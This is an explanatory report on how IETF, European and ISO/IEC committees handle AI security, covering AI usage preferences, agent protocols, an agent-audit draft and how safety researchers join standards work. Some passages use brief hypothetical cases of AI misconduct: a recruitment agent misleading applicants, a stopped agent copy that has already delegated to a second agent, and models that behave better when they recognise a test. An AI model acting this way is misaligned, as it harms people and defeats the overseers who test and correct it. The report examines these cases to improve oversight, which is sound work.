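ETSI has a committee for AI security, whereas the IETF expects every group that writes a protocol to deal with security itself. Each RFC, a document published by the IETF, must include a section on security considerations. Under guidance that Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver wrote in 2003, authors must consider attacks such as eavesdropping, replaying old messages and altering messages in transit, and explain which attacks they leave out and why.

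### What a security review catches

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone can post. If a working group adopts it, people argue over it at meetings and on a public mailing list until the chairs issue a "last call" for objections. The chairs then judge whether the group has reached rough consensus, sometimes after a show of hands.

After that, the draft goes to a last call across the whole IETF. Volunteers from the security directorate, specialists who review drafts from every area, usually read the text at this point. An area director, one of the people who approve RFCs, can hold up a draft until its authors deal with a serious problem.

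Suppose a draft describes how a recruitment tool asks a calendar service to book an interview. A security reviewer would ask what happens if somebody copies the request and sends it again. If the service would book a second interview, the draft needs an expiry time or a number that works only once. The reviewer can find this fault without knowing anything about recruitment or AI.

Suppose the tool emails applicants with career gaps the same false message as in the ETSI example. It encrypts each message and proves its identity to the mail server, and each message reaches the right person. A security reviewer would have nothing to report, because the protocol worked correctly.

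Rescorla and Korver's guidance explains part of this limit. Protocol authors normally assume that an attacker controls the network but not the computers at either end, because a protocol can do little once one end is compromised. This assumption works well for two people exchanging private email, but not for an AI agent that causes harm, since the agent is itself one of the ends.

### The AI Preferences group

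Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from certain pages. Many publishers now want to distinguish between uses, for example by allowing a search engine to use an article but not allowing a company to train a model on it. The IETF chartered the AI Preferences group for this purpose on 7 January 2025.

The charter of the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* group calls for a common vocabulary, ways of attaching preferences to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. It excludes technical enforcement, checks on a crawler's identity, registries of preferences, and auditing or other transparency measures for AI training. A company could therefore ignore every preference it reads without violating any standard the group is writing.

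Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan chair the group. Its page does not give their employers, but the minutes of another session list Krishnan under Cisco, the network equipment maker. The vocabulary's editors are Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, and Martin Thomson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Thomson also edits the draft on attaching preferences with Gary Illyes, who co-wrote the IETF's 2022 standard for robots.txt while working at Google. IETF drafts show their authors' employers on the first page, so outsiders can learn more about who writes the text than they can at JTC 21 or SC 42.

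### Why the last call failed

In June 2025, the chairs reported that the group was close to finishing. In the version that went to last call in September, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had four categories. The broadest, automated processing, included search and AI training. AI training included the training of generative models, which produce text or images.

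Several participants objected to the whole approach. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) summarises their main point as AI being "a technique, not a purpose". For a publisher, refusing the use of AI would be something like refusing the use of the Python programming language. Search engines also use AI at many stages, even when they only produce a list of links, so a newspaper that opted out of AI might disappear from search results.

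At its October meeting in Zürich, the group moved from categories based on a system's inputs towards categories based on its outputs, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). The new proposal covered AI output, search and the production of foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt.

The objection was technical and, at least on search engines, plainly right. The open process let people raise it before publication, and the chairs did not push the draft through. But the group had worked for eight months on categories with a basic flaw, which suggests that too few people who understood how search engines use AI had studied those categories closely. In the month of the last call, the area director moved both deadlines from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the group history on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page.

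### What does it mean to train a model?

The new category soon had problems too. At an online meeting in March 2026, participants discussed whether producing a foundation model includes fine-tuning (further training a finished model for a narrower use). The IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026) minutes record that one participant, listed as Timid Robot, hoped people at AI companies could help with a definition.

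Another participant, Pedro, answered immediately, suggesting that the group ask whether the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) change. He also warned against defining foundation models by their number of parameters, since researchers keep finding ways to make smaller models more capable. Both points are sound, so the group did have some of the knowledge it needed. Chris Needham raised the separate difficulty that publishers have to use the vocabulary and "aren't going to be experts on model creation".

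An AI company could have explained fine-tuning, but it would also have had an interest in the answer, because a narrower definition of training leaves it fewer refusals to consider. Asking AI companies for help therefore brings in both knowledge of how models work and a commercial stake in the text, much as a company's draft policy does at JTC 21.

The group met for three days in Toronto in April. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants agreed to remove the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", because the vocabulary could work without them, and to delete "large" from the description of the models. They also debated whether a model trained to classify things, such as a spam filter, can inherently generate content. Someone who trains models could have explained that the answer depends on the model. A small classifier may only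 be able to sort messages into two categories, while a language model that sorts email can usually write it too.

The definition of training changed repeatedly:

| Date | What counts as training |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Training any machine-learning model or AI, with generative models as a subcategory |
| October 2025 | Training or fine-tuning a foundation model |
| April 2026 | Producing or refining any AI model, with no mention of weights or parameters |
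| September 2026 | Changing the learned parameters of a generative AI model |

In Toronto, participants removed weights and parameters from the definition, partly to avoid technical loopholes. They also preferred a broad definition in a poll, after some warned that a company could train a model for another purpose and later use it to generate content. The current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), reverses both choices. It leaves out the training of models that perform only non-generative tasks, even if they could do more. If a company later used such a model to write articles, the definition would presumably cover it from then on, but the company would already have trained it on the newspaper's text.

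All the decisions in Toronto were subject to confirmation on the mailing list, so the editors could propose something else. Even so, the reversals show that a central term was still unsettled after twenty months. Nottingham had told the March meeting of the IETF (2026) that the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them, and that the chairs were now trying to finish a "minimum viable product". The group missed its second deadline too, and the September draft carries a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS".

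### What the vocabulary says about security

The draft's security section has three sentences. The first is "Preferences are not a security mechanism." The second refers readers to an explanation of what a preference means, and the third to another RFC's advice on processing the format safely. A separate proposal from April, *AIPREF Vocabulary Exclusions* (2026), would have exempted certain uses in the public interest. Its security section only refers readers back to the vocabulary.

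Keller and Thomson write that the specification does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, and does not address when they should. Elsewhere in the draft, they deal with the familiar security problem that a reader often cannot tell who expressed a preference. A line in robots.txt, for example, shows only that it came from that server.

The problem matters because, under the draft's default rule, a refusal overrides a permission when the two conflict. If a newspaper forbids training and somebody adds a false permission, a company that sees both should treat training as forbidden. But a forged refusal would also override a real permission, so somebody who attached one to a charity's public health advice might prevent a model from being trained on it. A security reviewer is well placed to notice this risk.

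The same reviewer would have no reason to ask what happens if the refusals are genuine. Suppose hospitals forbid training on their pages about medicines, while the owners of an amateur health forum do not care. A company that follows everyone's preferences would then train its model on the forum but not on the hospitals' pages, and the model might give worse answers about doses. That would depend on what other data the company has. To find out, the group would need people who know how training data affects a model and people who know which wrong answers injure patients.

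The 2025 draft mentioned safety once, listing it with research, accessibility and other "widely recognized priorities" that could justify ignoring a preference. It gave the example of a website that builds a tool to detect harmful uploads. In Toronto, some participants wanted to keep such examples to reassure cautious libraries and universities. One participant, Glenn, strongly opposed making them exceptions, because setting policy on access to the internet went beyond the group's charter. The current draft takes no position on what might justify ignoring a preference.

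The deletion may make little difference for most safety tools, since a tool that only classifies uploads no longer falls under the AI training category. But fine-tuning a generative model to study how it misbehaves does, and a researcher doing that work can no longer cite a sentence in the draft that recognises safety as a reason to go ahead.

Publishers told the group about harms from AI, mostly to themselves. In Toronto they described people using AI tools instead of visiting small websites, and false answers that damage a publisher's reputation, such as recipes stitched together from several sources. The group's members are well suited to recording what publishers want, but less able to judge what a model trained under those preferences will do.

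### New protocols for AI agents

Agents raise the problem more directly, because they act on other people's systems. Two agent protocols are already widely used: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects a model to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents pass tasks to each other. Both now belong to projects at the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software.

In March 2026, the IETF held a session in Shenzhen to coordinate its own ideas about agent-to-agent communication. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes the session as an overview that was not meant to create a working group. More concrete proposals followed at the July meeting in Vienna, including agentproto, which Krishnan (2026) proposed in *Agent Communication Protocols*. Its supporters wanted a common way to keep track of a conversation when several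 agents take part, or when a user moves from voice to text or cancels half of a task. The presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba. Most of these companies build or run networks and have extensive expertise in maintaining connections.

The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) give the results of several shows of hands. A BoF ("birds of a feather") session is a preliminary discussion that may lead to a working group.

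| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Support for forming a group was much stronger than support for the proposed scope, and the chairs took both questions back to the mailing list. The last two rows may matter more in the end, because a protocol can't make agents safer if nobody implements it. More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement them.

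The draft charter put "AI agent behavioral security" out of scope. Altanai Bisht objected to excluding it entirely. She did not expect the protocol to prevent deepfakes, but wanted it to carry signals that would help applications detect fake calls and other misuse. Krishnan answered that decisions about what an agent may do, and how to communicate that policy, belonged in the OAuth group.

OAuth is the IETF's standard for giving one service limited access to another without handing over a password. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the OAuth working group spent part of the autumn examining whether its assumptions still hold when agents act with less human involvement. The group is therefore a reasonable place to settle questions about permissions. But the recruitment tool has permission to send email even when the email misleads an applicant,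 so OAuth's specialists would see a valid request. If each group leaves questions about behaviour to another, they may never be addressed.

None of the new proposals had produced a working group by the end of July. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* page listed the group as "Not chartered yet". DAWN, a proposal on how agents find each other, also did not get a charter at the Vienna meeting, according to Hayes in *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support*.

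### An agent that nobody has to trust

One proposal starts from the possibility that the agent itself is at fault. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a session on recording what agents do and on whose authority. The proponents were Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson, Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT and Pam Dingle of Microsoft. The IETF declined the request on 6 July without giving a reason, according to the request's history (IETF, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The proposal got its session in November, at IETF 127 in San Francisco. The agenda set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for debate on the scope and charter.

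The accompanying draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To get a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

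Under the proposed design, each participant keeps its own records and marks them with a shared identifier. The user's software records the request for a cheap flight. Each agent records which tasks and permissions it passed on, and the airline's service records the booking it received. Other records show when permissions changed, for example because the user approved a higher price. An auditor can then put the records in order and find the step at which the request for a cheap flight became a business-class booking.

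An agent might keep false records, so the design does not rely on them alone. The airline also records the request it received, and a separate service can enter records in a log that nobody can alter undetected. If the booking agency's agent reports that it asked for the cheapest seat but the airline recorded a different request, the auditor knows to examine that request.

The security section states that "the Agent is *not* trusted", which departs from the usual assumption that both ends of a connection are sound. Kühlewind and Birkholz then list the design's limits. It fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes, and it does not solve "the alignment of the model behind the Agent", meaning whether the model pursues the goals people intended.

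The draft also leaves stopping an agent in the middle of a task out of scope, so an auditor would normally learn of the harm after it happened. That is soon enough if a refund can fix the harm, but it would help little if an agent had deleted a hospital's patient records. The draft is an individual contribution that no working group has adopted.

### Should a protocol body judge an agent's behaviour?

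Many IETF participants would oppose setting rules about harmful behaviour in a protocol, with good reason. The same protocol may carry a recruiter's emails, a hospital's test results and a teenager's homework, and its designers cannot know which behaviour would be harmful in each case. Glenn's objection in Toronto also applies, since nobody gave the IETF a mandate to set such rules. Richard Barnes suggested in Vienna that even the session problem looked like one for applications, and Stephen Farrell wanted to wait until others had built something that worked.

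The AI Preferences group's record is perhaps the best argument for restraint. The group spent twenty months on a few categories of use, for preferences that nobody has to follow, without reaching agreement. A group that tried to define dangerous or unfair behaviour by agents would probably take longer and do worse.

Protocol designers arguably affect what agents can do without consequences, even if they never discuss behaviour, because their choices about identity, delegation and logging determine what an employer, a regulator or a court can do later. Flanagan's account of the November meeting, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), describes a discussion between the OAuth group and WIMSE, a group that works on identifying running software. They discussed the difference between identifying a program and identifying one running copy of it.

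Suppose an employer runs 50 copies of the recruitment agent, one for each department, and one copy starts misleading applicants. If the mail server can identify only the program, it has to block all 50 copies or none. If every copy has its own identity, the employer can stop the faulty one. But that copy may already have created a second agent and given it permission to send email. Unless the protocol links the two, the second agent can keep sending email after the first is stopped.

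Participants in Vienna saw several of these problems. Pamela Dingle said that starting a session is easy but revoking it is hard, especially if the agent can no longer be reached. Naveed Ihsanullah noted that credentials expire, so an auditor who finds a harmful action months later may be unable to tell who was responsible for the agent. He asked whether the group would treat lasting ownership as a gap. Protocol engineers are the right people to solve both problems, and they don't need a theory of how AI models misbehave to do so.

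However, more traceability can make users less safe. Flanagan describes people who use agents to help them with websites because of a disability, or to look for new work without their current clients finding out. If every service sees the same identifier, a company could combine the records and learn about the disability or the job search. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge this danger and suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting identifiers so that only an auditor can read them.

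They also suggest recording only a hash of a sensitive text, a kind of fingerprint that can confirm a copy is genuine without revealing what the text said. If the employer deletes its agent's emails after 30 days, a rejected applicant who complains in the third month will find a reliable record that the agent sent a message, but perhaps no copy of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave redaction and retention to a later document. Whoever writes it will need advice from people who have investigated unfair rejections and people who know what a leaked prompt can reveal about a disabled user.

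## How do outside AI safety researchers get into the committees?

At the IETF, a researcher can join a mailing list and write to Kühlewind and Birkholz the same day. Taking part is free but takes time, and the text can change until the steering group approves it. ISO/IEC, ETSI and CEN-CENELEC work through countries or organisations, so a researcher first has to find one that will send them.

Suppose a researcher has found that some models behave better when they recognise a test. A provider that relies on test results may then record a lower risk than the system poses when customers use it. The researcher wants the European risk management standard to include one sentence requiring providers to check for this behaviour.

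| Way in | What the researcher can do | Main costs | When the text can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards body | Read working drafts, write text, attend meetings and help to settle the country's vote | Usually a fee, plus unpaid time and travel; confidentiality | From the first draft |
| Liaison organisation | Read drafts, submit text and attend expert meetings, without a vote | An application by the organisation, plus unpaid time | From the first draft |
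| EU-funded stakeholder organisation | Comment and attend meetings without joining a national body | Having to speak for consumers, workers, small firms or the environment | From the first draft |
| Public enquiry | Read the complete draft and comment on it | A few days' work | Late, and sometimes only in the next edition |
| IETF mailing list (for IETF texts only) | Read everything, propose text and object | Time | Until approval |

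A national body offers the most influence. In Britain, the ART/1 committee presents the country's views to both SC 42 and JTC 21, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence committee*, so a researcher who joins it can follow both. The researcher must persuade the national committee as well as the working group, and is not allowed to show the draft to outside colleagues. That rule is awkward for scientists, who normally check descriptions of an experiment with the people who ran it.

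An organisation can take part through a liaison instead of a national committee. ETUC explained in May 2024 that a non-profit outside SC 42 can apply for a "Category C" liaison by filling in a form for each working group it wants to follow. JTC 21's partners include Equinet (a network of national equality bodies), 5Rights (which campaigns for children's rights online) and ForHumanity (which writes audit criteria for AI).

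The public enquiry is the easiest way into JTC 21 but the least reliable. Anyone in a member country may comment, but ETUC warned that some national consultations close before the overall deadline. A researcher's proposed sentence might be one of a thousand comments, and under the October 2025 shortcut it could miss the first edition.

Access before the public enquiry makes a large difference. ETUC's task force reviewed the drafts on risk and quality management in June 2025 and sent its comments to the working group, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The public enquiry on the risk management draft opened about eleven months later. By then the working group had already dealt with its internal objections, and its members had little reason to change text they had agreed on.

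The researcher could also propose a separate standard on models that detect when they are being tested. But ETUC reports that projects the Commission has not requested are frozen until the responsible working group has dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.

### Safety organisations with a seat

SaferAI, a French non-profit that models AI risks, has the best-documented role. In May, its standardisation lead, James Gealy, was co-editing the European risk management standard, editing ISO/IEC 42119-8 on benchmarking and red teaming, and leading a new preliminary project in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). AI Standards Hub's *James Gealy* confirms the first two roles. SaferAI's founder is also a technical expert at ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, according to the profile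 *Siméon Campos*. SaferAI's representatives attended JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting in national delegations, so they came in through national bodies.

Gealy spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer, testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, and has written technical procedures. SaferAI has studied how advanced models could strengthen cyberattacks. Large companies similarly send experts to committees who can refer technical questions to specialist colleagues. This arrangement probably suits standards work better than sending a researcher who has never written a requirement.

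An editor can propose wording but needs the group's agreement to keep it. In JTC 21, the Commission's request also limits what Gealy could add, because it ties the standards to a system's intended purpose. The SC 42 projects leave more room to address dangerous capabilities, but a preliminary project only explores a subject, and SC 42 may never turn it into a standard.

Drafts are confidential and standards are unsigned, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences Gealy wrote or changed. SaferAI's position is good evidence of access, but it does not show that SaferAI improved any particular risk clause.

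MLCommons has had a more visible influence. After SC 42's Sydney meeting in October 2025, it reported that two documents in the ISO/IEC 42119 testing series cite its benchmarks as examples of standardised testing. The effect is small, since companies can choose another method. MLCommons also benefits from the citations, which may lead more companies to use its tests.

MLCommons was also contributing to two other documents. One is Gealy's standard on benchmarks, where it can draw on its experience with AILuminate, a set of safety tests. The other is guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001, in which it wants companies to use benchmarks throughout a system's life instead of only as a final check. Researchers who do not want to join a national body can contribute through MLCommons' working group on AI risk and reliability.

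*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes that test advanced models are well placed to help develop international standards. However, NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) shows that in the United States, the people who test the most capable models and the people who attend the committees work in separate units.

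NIST is the US agency for measurement and standards. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arranges access to models before release and works on security tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory does the committee work. It supplies the editor of SC 42's project on reporting AI incidents and has contributed to two parts of the testing series that deal with red teaming. The two units work together, so CAISI's findings may reach SC 42 through the laboratory, but NIST does not credit CAISI with a role in the committee. NIST also openly treats standards as a way to advance American AI.

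The UK's AI Security Institute does not appear in the public accounts of SC 42 or JTC 21. This is weak evidence that it does not take part, because neither committee publishes its members' employers.

Other safety researchers work on standards from outside the committees. Tekla Emborg of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, helped update the guide by Pouget and colleagues that explains the European process to newcomers. Barrett, Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, adapted ISO/IEC 23894 and a NIST framework to general-purpose models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). A developer could use their advice alongside the ISO standard, so it might improve practice even if no committee adopts it.

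### Text from outside the room

A researcher can sometimes get a sentence into a draft without joining a committee. In April 2024, JTC 21's risk management group planned to add an annex to its standard, a "Risk Catalogue" listing sources of AI risk, the harm they could cause and possible remedies. Few members could have written it alone, so Koen Holtman, a Dutch expert who works with the AI Standards Lab, wrote a style guide for contributors.

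The guide explained how to write in the committee's language, and members could share it with outsiders. Outside experts could then write entries together and give them to a member to submit. In the test-recognition example, the researcher could have described the problem, its consequences and a way to check for it without seeing the confidential draft.

The AI Standards Lab also published its own catalogue on general-purpose AI, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). The Lab placed the text in the public domain and avoided wording covered by other people's copyright. This makes the text easier to use in European standards, because CEN and CENELEC take over the rights to use what experts contribute, and drafters cannot hand over rights they do not own.

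JTC 21's group also drew on PLOT4ai, a library of threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. It later moved this material out of the standard, probably into the advisory checklist. The move may have had little legal effect, because an annex to the standard might also have been only advisory. But an annex would have kept the catalogue in the same document as providers' duties. Whether the AI Standards Lab's text was among the contributions is not public.

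NIST is trying a similar idea earlier in the process. It started its "Zero Drafts" project after people involved in AI standards told NIST that they urgently needed some standards and needed expertise from a much wider range of people. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline and invites comments by email and at listening sessions. It then writes a fuller draft, collects more comments and submits the result to a standards body.

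The pilot covers how to document datasets and models and how to test AI. The researcher's finding would fit the testing topic well, and they could submit it by email. In March 2026, NIST was still turning its outlines into full text, so it did not yet know whether a committee would keep outsiders' additions.

### Public money mostly pays for representation

The EU helps four stakeholder organisations take part in standardisation. The European Commission gave the Ombudsman these figures, which are yearly averages and cover work on all standards, including AI:

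| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | EU grants | Activity in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mainly follows the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the inclusiveness group and joins technical discussions |

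Together they receive about €4.2 million a year. The share spent on AI is unknown, so it is hard to compare the money with the results. ECOS gets more than twice as much as ETUC but does less in JTC 21, perhaps because other standards matter more to the environment. The Commission found in its own evaluation that the grants cover most of the organisations' costs, but that long procedures and a lack of standardisation skills still hold the organisations back.

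These organisations bring knowledge as well as a point of view. ANEC produced a checklist for judging whether AI standards protect fundamental rights. In December 2025, it held a webinar on vulnerable consumers with Malcolm Fisk, a professor of ageing who is also ANEC's expert in one of the committee's working groups. Someone with that background may see at once why an older person would misunderstand an automated decision or give up on an appeal, while most engineers on the committee would have to ask.

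The grants pay mainly for knowledge of how faulty systems harm people. An expert on ageing, for example, could explain why a wrong answer about medicines is dangerous. This is a reasonable use of the money, since people who will live with a standard deserve a say in it whether or not they understand neural networks. But it leaves others to supply the technical knowledge of how faults in a model can go undetected, such as that of the researcher in the example, who could explain why the test did not reveal the wrong answer.

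The Commission also names Equinet, 5Rights and Algorithm Audit as active participants. Equinet mainly knows about discrimination, and 5Rights about children. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias, has both knowledge of harm and technical skill.

StandICT.eu comes closer to funding experts who know how AI fails. This EU initiative pays individual experts to work on IT standards, and the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes it as support for "experts in need". Barberá is one of its fellows and works on risk management and cybersecurity, according to StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21*. Barberá's title slide for *AI Risk Management as the Foundation for Compliance, Safety, and Trust* reads "AI Risk & Safety Researcher".

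Fellows can have different specialities. StandICT.eu's *Bruno Banelli* describes a fellow from the Croatian company Novarq whose proposal is on the same risk management standard but is listed under cybersecurity. A safety researcher could apply for such a grant, though the academics Gornet interviewed called EU-backed funding small and uncertain.

Lauriane Aufrant, a French member of JTC 21, describes in StandICT.eu's *Lauriane Aufrant* how she used a fellowship partly to recruit newcomers and run introductory sessions for them. She writes that the pool of experts seemed too small for the Commission's varied demands. This may be among the most useful work a grant can fund, because someone who understands how models fail can waste months learning how to submit a comment.

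### What the inclusiveness group does

JTC 21 created its inclusiveness task group in January 2023, after SBS and ETUC jointly proposed it. ETUC has chaired the group from the start. Cezara Popovici of ANEC joined Philippe Saint-Aubin of ETUC as co-chair, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The group meets monthly, and its active participants include SBS, some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and Commission officials.

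Its newsletter had just over 70 direct recipients in May 2024 and about 500 subscribers by early 2026. It reports which drafts are advancing, when enquiries close and where a group needs help. For people who cannot read the drafts, it is often the best way to learn that a decision is coming. For instance, it carried the appeal for contributions to the datasets standard before there was a working draft.

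According to its May 2024 issue, the newsletter covered only standards in which societal groups were expected to take part. It left out many "purely technical" ones, whose readers would be IT specialists. That made sense for a trade union official with little time, but AI safety researchers may have the most to add to these technical standards. Later issues covered more of them, including one on using statistics to test whether neural networks are robust.

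The group also surveyed JTC 21's participants and presented proposals in Copenhagen for making the committee more inclusive. According to the Commission, the proposals are on the committee's restricted platform, so people outside the committee cannot read them. AFNOR used EU money to develop training for current and future members, and asked them what had made it hard to take part. Such training would help safety researchers who don't know the procedure, but it would do less for a committee in which nobody knows AI safety.

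### How the EU wrote its code for general-purpose models

For general-purpose models, the EU brought in the experts through a code of practice instead of formal standards. Lawmakers had added these models to the AI Act late and left many duties vague. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), they provided for a code because formal standardisation did not suit the short timetable. Companies can choose to follow the code to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

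The Commission's AI Office invited people to take part on 30 July 2024, and they had until 25 August to sign up. It also chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had applied, as the European Commission explains. Four groups divided the work:

| Group | Chair |
|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert |
| Identifying and assessing risk | Matthias Samwald |
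| Technical measures against risk | Yoshua Bengio |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake |

Bengio is a pioneer of modern machine learning and one of the best-known researchers warning about its dangers. Samwald studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. The people who first led the drafting of the safety chapter were therefore chosen for their expertise, whereas a convenor in JTC 21 may have been chosen for skill at reaching agreement.

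The European Commission reports that the AI Office had received almost 430 submissions to a consultation by the opening meeting. The chairs and vice-chairs then wrote a draft and revised it over several rounds of online discussion with participants. Participants could speak at the meetings or comment in writing within two weeks. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set a deadline of 28 November 2024 for written comments, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set one of 30 March.

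According to the European Commission, about 1,000 stakeholders took part in the working groups and in workshops for model providers. Anyone could read the third draft on a website with explanations, but only participants and observers could submit comments. The researcher in the example could have signed up without going through a national body, read the whole text and sent a paragraph about models that recognise when they are being tested. A chair who knew the research could have used the paragraph immediately, with no need to persuade a country's delegation first.

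The European Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, after about ten months of work. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits 13 independent experts with developing it and lists AI safety experts among the contributors. JTC 21's group was agreeing on a table of contents for its risk management standard in April 2024, and the standard was still a draft in July 2026. The comparison is somewhat unfair to JTC 21, because the code's drafters did not need votes from national bodies and their text gives no presumption of conformity.

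The code covers risks that the committees had largely not addressed. Companies with the most capable models must assess whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether people could lose control of it. A company that signs the safety chapter must look for these risks even if it never intended the model to have such abilities.

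Commitment 8 of the code also requires a provider to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The provider must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that suspects a model recognises when it is being tested could cite this requirement to request computing time to investigate.

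Even so, the code that independent experts wrote needed further explanation. In October 2026, more than a year after the code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report finds that the measure on the four responsibilities needs the most clarification, and offers companies a detailed checklist for it.

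Industry groups mostly called the code too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters gave in too easily to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. *Regulating AI Agents* supports part of the second complaint, concluding that industry influenced the code significantly and that both the code and the standards for high-risk systems give providers considerable freedom in how they comply.

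One dispute was over who should decide how much risk is acceptable. In April 2024, before the drafting began, SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute brought together more than 50 people, including several from JTC 21, to discuss the future code in Brussels. Several civil society organisations there wanted the code to set numerical limits, as other industries commonly do. The final code instead lets each company define its own levels of risk and justify them. The chairs knew far more about AI than most standards committees do, but they left companies much the same choice as the European risk management draft does.

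The code also binds only the companies that sign it. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. It must still obey the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

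## Who checks the committees' judgement before it takes legal effect?

The Commission decides whether to cite a finished standard, and therefore which standards give a presumption of conformity. No other public authority has to examine an AI Act standard before companies can rely on it. A company can refuse to sign the code of practice, as Meta did, but it cannot choose which standards give the presumption.

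### The officials who watch and review

In February 2026, the European Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21. Five worked in the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The other two, who dealt with cybersecurity and with coordinating digital standards, were less active. JTC 21 has five working groups, so there was about one active official for each. The observers explain the Act to the drafters but cannot vote.

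They also give the Commission early warning of problems. When it relied on outside consultants to assess standards, serious faults often emerged only after the standards bodies had finished, leading to rejections or further revision.

For the AI Act, the Commission decided to have its own staff check the draft harmonised standards. It can still hire consultants where it lacks expertise, but it believes that two AI Office units and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service, know enough about AI and standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft harmonised standard for the Act. They mainly found fault with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

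Such faults matter. If the bias and risk management standards each left a limit on error rates to the other, a provider could follow both without meeting any limit. But an experienced standards writer could find that gap without knowing how a model fails or whom it harms. The Commission's summary mentions no hazard that the drafters had overlooked or underrated. The drafts may have been too unfinished for reviewers to notice such errors, or the reviewers may have raised some in detailed comments that the summary leaves out.

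The Commission concluded from the exercise that it had the necessary expertise. This is weak evidence, because reviewers can report only the faults they recognise. An official who did not know that a low average can hide discrimination would have felt just as qualified afterwards. The Commission could test its expertise by giving the same drafts to a few outside specialists in discrimination and model failures and comparing their comments with its own.

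The unit that supplies most of the observers also takes part in the assessment. This saves time because the reviewers already know why the drafters chose their wording. But officials may also have to reject a compromise they watched the experts reach over many months, while the Commission itself is pressing the committee to hurry.

### What the checklist can catch

The reviewers used a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC had agreed on for the outside consultants. The Commission plans to use it for the final assessments too. The table applies the checklist's criteria to two hypothetical clauses. One accepts any system whose overall error rate stays below 5%. The other, like the risk management draft, leaves the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk.

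| Criterion | Overall error rate below 5% | Criteria set by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Is coherent with EU legislation | Doubtful, if the average hides harm to a small group | Probably met |
| Leaves no room for arbitrary choices | Met | Doubtful, since the provider picks the level |
| Does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably | Doubtful, since it decides what "acceptable" means | Probably met |
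| Has reproducible tests that can show compliance | Met | Depends on the criteria |
| Concerns the product, not the company's competence or resources | Met | Doubtful, since it tells the provider what to do |

The averaging clause does well on the checklist because it is precise, and the checklist mostly tests for precision. A reviewer could still reject the clause under Article 9, but would first have to know what an average can hide.

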